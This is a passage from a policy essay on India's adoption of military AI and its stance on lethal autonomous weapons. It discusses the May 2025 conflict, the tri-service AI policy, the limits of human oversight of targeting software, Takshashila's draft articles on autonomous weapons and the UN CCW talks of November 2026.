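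Both assessments can be right. India had two weeks between the Pahalgam attack and its first strikes, so commanders could agree in advance on who would hit what. Software that combines radar, satellite and drone data during a battle needs permanent links between the services, and a well-planned opening strike does not show that India has them. The fighting in May 2025 therefore weakens Madhavan's argument about silos less than the official account suggests.

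The conflict gives less support to her argument about state-owned firms. Bharat Electronics, a state-owned company, built Akashteer, one of the most praised Indian systems of the conflict. Akashteer combines the army's radar tracks into a single picture and helps assign guns and missiles to incoming drones and aircraft. Ranjan (2026), in *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*, cites its success, together with some 650 contracts between the defence ministry's innovation scheme and start-ups, as evidence that India already has the pieces of a home-grown defence AI. (*Atmanirbharta* is Hindi for self-reliance.) Akashteer shows that state firms can build effective systems, though one good product does not make it wise to depend on them for everything.

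Akashteer's record is not enough evidence about AI to support Ranjan's argument. Madhavan and Sahu distinguish software that follows rules written by experts from software that learns its own rules from data, and note that the older, rule-based kind already outperforms people in some air defence tasks. Akashteer's success may have come more from fast communications and well-written rules than from anything it learned. The fighting also lasted only four days, which is too short to judge how learning systems cope when an enemy changes its tactics to fool them.

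### The tri-service AI policy

By March 2026 the Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of India's army, navy and air force, had drawn up a common AI policy for the three services. Pubby (2026) reported in *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, an Economic Times article, that the policy formally accepts lethal autonomous weapons systems, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and software that predicts events on the battlefield. It also calls for close work with companies and universities and for "meaningful human oversight".

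On paper, it answers several of Madhavan's complaints. She had wanted clearer policy guidelines, and a joint headquarters had written them for all three services and invited private industry to take part. In October 2026 the same headquarters signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, a private Indian AI company. The agreement covers projects in all three services, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, training, knowledge management and decision support among its subjects. The memorandum is a statement of intent, and its results will depend largely on whether the services give Sarvam enough of their data to build something useful.

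### Faster adoption or more caution

Those who want India to move faster point mainly to its neighbours. In *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, the air power think tank CAPSS says China's military has built its entire modernisation around AI, with help from companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and that a Pakistani AI centre is passing its work to Pakistan's armed forces. Madhavan and Sahu also expect China to push India into adopting AI, but say India should first find out what Chinese systems can and cannot do, since little is known about either. Joshi, in *AI in Modern Warfare*, published by the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, wants India to close selected gaps instead of trying to match China everywhere. He would concentrate on weapons that give a weaker side an advantage and on links between the services, with humans in command.

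More cautious commentators worry about speed itself. Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026) reports that Sujan Chinoy, a former Indian ambassador, told the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing in September 2026 that AI was reducing the time available for decisions and creating new vulnerabilities. He wanted governments to agree urgently on global norms. CAPSS favours rapid adoption but also warns that an enemy could manipulate the software or disable a single component on which everything else depends.

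Targeting software can be unreliable even when its error rates are low. In a hypothetical example, software scans images of 10,000 vehicles near a border, 20 of which are enemy missile launchers. It recognises 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. It therefore flags 19 launchers and about 100 vehicles that are not launchers.

| | Vehicles | Flagged as launchers |
|---|---|---|
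| Real launchers | 20 | 19 |
| Other vehicles | 9,980 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 119 |

About five in six of the flagged vehicles are not launchers. An officer who spends four minutes on each flagged vehicle needs almost eight hours to check them all. If the commander wants an answer in half an hour, the officer has 15 seconds for each vehicle, which makes "meaningful human oversight" very hard. Something similar may have happened in Gaza. Madhavan and Sahu cite reports that Israeli personnel exercised little discretion in approving strikes on people flagged by a program called Lavender.

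The software in the example is still useful because it has reduced 10,000 vehicles to 119, which a second drone could inspect more closely. The danger comes from treating its output as a list of targets, and it grows when there is less time to check that output. In a crisis between nuclear-armed states, a mistaken strike could also provoke a response that neither government had planned for.

Precision could make wars more likely in another way. General Anil Chauhan, then Chief of Defence Staff, said in August 2025 that governments had become more willing to use force because short conflicts could now achieve political aims, and that precise strikes reduced the cost of war. Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) quotes his remarks. If he is right, AI that makes strikes more accurate will also make leaders more willing to order them. Ramanathan had argued in 2019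 that India needed room for a limited conventional war, and the fighting in May 2025 showed that it had some. Raman's study of Iran is a reason not to rely on this, because an opponent that survives the first strikes may prolong the war.

India told the UN General Assembly in October 2026 that it had developed a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy, based on principles including reliability, safety and transparency (Prokerala, *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*). The framework will restrain the armed services only if someone can use it to stop them from deploying a system that fails the evaluation.

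Much of the disagreement disappears when each use of AI is considered separately. India can quickly adopt AI for tasks like predicting engine failures in trucks, and learn from its mistakes, because a false alarm only wastes a mechanic's afternoon. It has good reason to move more slowly with software that chooses targets. China's progress does not change that, because an unreliable weapon would not help India keep up.

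### Partners and US–China competition

Ramanathan has said little in public about technology competition between the United States and China. He was one of four speakers on *High-tech Developments between U.S. & India*, a June 2023 episode of the podcast All Things Policy about the India–US technology agreements. The episode's description does not attribute a view to any of the speakers, so it is evidence only of his interest in the agreements.

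His co-written papers give a better idea of the partners he has in mind. The 2023 war paper describes I2U2, India's grouping with Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, favourably and suggests that India could deal with the American subsidiaries of Israeli companies if Israel became isolated. It warns that India would lose influence and technological cooperation in West Asia if it returned to the more equidistant diplomacy of the 1990s. In the 2024 paper, Madhavan and Ramanathan list Iran's growing closeness to China among the reasons why relations between India and Iran have weakened. Both papers assume that India will get much of its advanced technology from the United States and its friends, but neither discusses AI or considers what India should do if Washington restricts sales.

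Madhavan and Sahu want India to find "trusted partners" to help it develop and buy military AI in a reasonable time. They also cite the exploding pagers in Lebanon in September 2024 as an example of what an enemy can do once it gets into a supply chain. Ranjan takes the opposite view of partners and wants India to own its code.

Owning the code would protect India from a foreign company that withdrew its software or hid something in it, but India would still need foreign hardware, since the most capable AI processors are mostly American designs made in Taiwan. An Indian model would therefore depend on American export policy and on peace between China and Taiwan. Joint ventures of the kind Ramanathan recommended for drones could bring some production to India, as the Adani group's venture with the Israeli firm Elbit aims to do for the Hermes 900 drone. Moving production of advanced chips to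 India would take many years, and until then India's best protection is to buy from several suppliers and keep a stock of the parts it cannot make.

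## Rules for autonomous weapons and other dangerous technologies

The Indian government has to decide which international limits on military AI to accept. The Takshashila Institution has published two detailed texts on autonomous weapons but lists neither under Ramanathan's name. He has written about rules for biological weapons and lunar exploration.

### Biological weapons and the Moon

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In *The New Bioweapons Peril*, Naik and Ramanathan (2022) explain why attempts to add inspections failed. An inspector can judge a chemical plant partly by how much of a hazardous substance it stores, but that test does not work for germs because they multiply. Peaceful laboratories also handle many of the same organisms as weapons makers. An American official warned in 1991 that weak inspections would miss secret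 sites and create false confidence, while thorough ones would expose companies to espionage. The convention's members then spent years on a plan for mandatory declarations and random checks, which the United States rejected in 2001.

Naik and Ramanathan looked instead for measures that states might accept. They proposed a permanent scientific board that would rate each combination of technique and organism by risk. Editing the genes of a flu virus, for example, would rank far above growing ordinary E. coli. Laboratories doing riskier work would follow stricter rules. They also wanted penalties for violators and a database of disease outbreaks to help investigators tell an attack from a natural epidemic.

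Naik and Ramanathan conceded that penalties are hard to enforce without mandatory verification, and this is the weakest part of their plan. The Soviet Union stockpiled pathogens in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and a government willing to do that would not report honestly to a scientific board. They also thought a nuclear threat would not be credible against a small biological attack, such as one on livestock, even though India's no-first-use pledge makes an exception for biological attacks.

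In *Understanding the Lunar Governance Challenge*, Ramanathan (2024) worries more about vague definitions than about verification. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states must avoid "harmful interference" with one another, but they still dispute what that means. The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of non-binding principles, allow signatories to declare safety zones around their activities on the Moon. The zones are supposed to be temporary, but the accords set no time limit, so one around a permanent base could last for decades. He says little about verification beyond noting that the 1967 treaty lets members visit each other's lunar facilities if they give notice.

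In Ramanathan's account, the 1979 Moon Treaty gained little support because it ignored the interests of major powers. It would have placed lunar mining under an international regime. Only 17 states have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. India helped negotiate the treaty in the 1970s, when it was new to space and wanted to hold back the leading countries, but it signed without ratifying. Ramanathan thinks India now needs room for its own missions as well as "reasonable restraints" on countries ahead of it. He expected strong rules to be most likely if the United States and China both became capable on the Moon, because each would then have more reason to accept mutual limits.

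In a paper with Naik, Ramanathan gave up on traditional inspections and proposed weaker measures that more states could accept. Yet he later recommended that India publicly state its preference for a new, legally binding treaty on the Moon, even though the government saw poor prospects for one soon. The two papers suggest that he judges each technology separately, so they do not show whether he would want a treaty on autonomous weapons.

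### Madhavan on what makes a ban possible

In her June 2025 paper on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), Madhavan compared earlier arms control agreements on six points: how useful the weapon is, how far the technology has developed, how much states need it, how easily others can check compliance, how strong the norms against it are, and how horrible it seems.

She concluded that a complete ban on LAWS is very unlikely because armed forces expect a large advantage from them and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a weapon acted alone. A UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have hunted down soldiers in Libya without a human command. Turkey denied it, and the claim is hard to verify because an attack by an autonomous drone can look identical to one by a remotely piloted drone.

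Her comparison supports the point about military advantage more than the one about verification. She rates compliance with the bioweapons ban as very hard to check, yet states agreed to it, apparently because they saw little military use for such weapons. Poor verification may not stop governments from signing a ban, but it makes cheating easier, as the Soviet programme showed.

Madhavan's most original argument is that the risk of hitting the wrong target rises in direct proportion to a weapon's ability to loiter, because a weapon that loiters longer encounters more possible targets. If a drone scanned 200 civilian trucks an hour and mistook one in every 1,000 for a missile launcher, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a half-hour flight and two in a ten-hour flight.

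Endurance can also make a weapon safer if a person supervises it. An operator whose drone can wait has time to look at a truck again, while the operator of a fast missile may have to decide in seconds. The main danger is a weapon that has long endurance and is free to attack unsupervised.

Madhavan recommended that states accept responsibility for everything their LAWS do, limit the weapons' freedom to attack according to their range, endurance and surroundings, and keep them out of nuclear forces. She wanted India to promote these principles through non-binding measures first and to support a treaty once they had spread. She advised India to keep calling a treaty premature until then.

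Madhavan warns that powerful states may apply non-binding rules selectively against weaker ones, which is a reason to want a treaty early. But she expects binding rules only after armed forces have used autonomous weapons extensively in combat. By then, more armies would depend on them, and some of the harm the rules should prevent would already have happened.

### Takshashila's six articles

Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS* (November 2025) turns similar ideas into six draft articles. Its authorship is unclear, so it should not be attributed to either Madhavan or Ramanathan.

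The first article would change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Many governments count a weapon as LAWS only if it attacks entirely by itself, so the rules don't cover a drone that does everything except give final approval. Takshashila wants the definition to depend on how many functions a system can perform autonomously, with human control as a condition of use. It also warns of an "autonomy cascade", in which armed forces automate one task after another until people are no longer involved in decisions that need them.

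The second article calls for limits on how long and over how large an area LAWS may operate. It also sorts weapons by their autonomy and destructive potential:

| Risk level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons, fully autonomous lethal weapons, and "unpredictable" weapons that keep learning after deployment |
| High | Swarms and semi-autonomous nuclear weapons |
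| Medium | Other semi-autonomous weapons, and the sensors and shooters of autonomous systems |

For high-risk systems, a person would control the whole process from identifying a target to striking it, and could stop it at any point. The third article would forbid weapons that loiter for long periods from attacking on their own. Weapons that barely loiter could navigate and identify targets more autonomously, but a named operator would still control the decision to kill.

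The fourth article would bar states from using LAWS with nuclear strike capabilities. The fifth sets separate rules for land, sea and air. On land, for example, an operator would have to confirm each target and check whether enemy soldiers were surrendering. Under the sixth, India would seek a legally binding instrument only after states had widely adopted the other principles.

### Contradictions in the proposal

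The glossary limits LAWS to weapons that can select targets and use lethal force without human oversight, but the first article would include weapons that have such oversight. For example, a drone that finds its own targets but cannot fire until an officer approves is a semi-autonomous weapon under the glossary, and a medium risk. It could also count as LAWS under the first article, which would make it unclear whether the drone belonged in the "medium" or the "unacceptable" row of the table.

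Takshashila is also unclear about whether it wants a ban. In its table, it lists fully autonomous lethal weapons as an unacceptable risk, which would normally mean that nobody should use them. But in the rest of the text, it sets conditions for using LAWS responsibly and describes an outright ban as unlikely. India's armed forces accepted LAWS in their 2026 AI policy, so a government adopting this proposal would need to know whether it had to reverse that decision.

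The nuclear rule has a similar flaw. Under the broad definition, the fourth article could forbid semi-autonomous nuclear weapons, but the table rates them only "high", a level at which Takshashila allows use under full human control. A country whose nuclear doctrine requires political leaders to order a launch already largely follows the table's version, but the article's version might restrict how it modernises its missiles.

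Clearer terms would solve most of these problems. "Autonomous weapons" could refer to all such systems, including those with human oversight. States would prohibit fully autonomous lethal weapons, weapons that keep learning after deployment, and any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear attack. They would regulate the rest through limits on time, area and explosive power.

The result would closely resemble the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. According to Madhavan, France, Germany, Austria and Pakistan want a treaty of this kind. Takshashila would then disagree with them mainly about when to make the rules binding.

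Lost communications would remain a problem even if the rules were better worded. Takshashila wants human oversight of every lethal action at sea, particularly for submarines, but radio works poorly underwater. On land, an enemy could jam the link between a drone and its operator. A drone that followed the rules would then have to hold fire or return home, while an opponent's fully autonomous drone could continue its attack. This is one of the strongest military arguments for full autonomy, and Takshashila does not answer it.

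Verification is also difficult, because a company could make a semi-autonomous drone fully autonomous with a software update that doesn't change its appearance. A scientific board like the one Naik and Ramanathan proposed for biology could partly help by revising risk ratings as software improved. But its experts could not tell which program a drone was running in a war unless the owner let them inspect it, and armed forces have even more reason than biotechnology companies to refuse.

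### India's official position

India has been active in the UN talks on LAWS and chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. As of June 2025, by Madhavan's account, India considered existing humanitarian law adequate and a new treaty premature. It favoured a non-binding political declaration and wanted the CCW to be the only forum for the subject.

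India has also stayed out of the declarations from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which began in The Hague in 2023. This is consistent with its insistence on working through the CCW, because the summits take place outside it. But staying out of non-binding declarations weakens India's case for voluntary measures.

The positions of India's neighbours complicate its argument for waiting. Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013, and has submitted treaty proposals. China officially supports a treaty against the use of fully autonomous weapons. If both meant what they said, a treaty could restrain the two armed forces that worry India most. Madhavan distrusts China's statements because China has strong incentives to develop such weapons and could share them with Pakistan. China's proposal also focuses on use, which would leave China free to build and store the weapons.

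### The UN talks in November 2026

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an international instrument on LAWS over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The agreement does not commit governments to binding rules.

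Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Activists accused Russia and the United States of preventing stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

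Supporters of a treaty want rules before autonomous weapons become too common to control. They can answer the objection that nobody has agreed on a definition by pointing out, as Madhavan herself does, that efforts to ban landmines and biological weapons began before states had settled formal definitions. The 98 governments could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with the landmine ban, where Russia and the United States would have no veto.

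Such a treaty might create a norm, but it would do little for India's security if its neighbours stayed out. India, China and Pakistan have not joined the landmine treaty, and Ramanathan's account of the Moon Treaty shows how little a treaty can achieve without the countries that have the technology. This is a good reason for India to want the major powers in any agreement, but a weaker one for opposing negotiations within the CCW, where India could reject a text that bound it but not China.

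India belongs to the CCW and did not block the November agreement. Thoni expects the next two years to establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states could regulate. India will therefore have to say which group it would put a drone in if the drone loiters for hours and chooses its own target, even if India considers a treaty premature.
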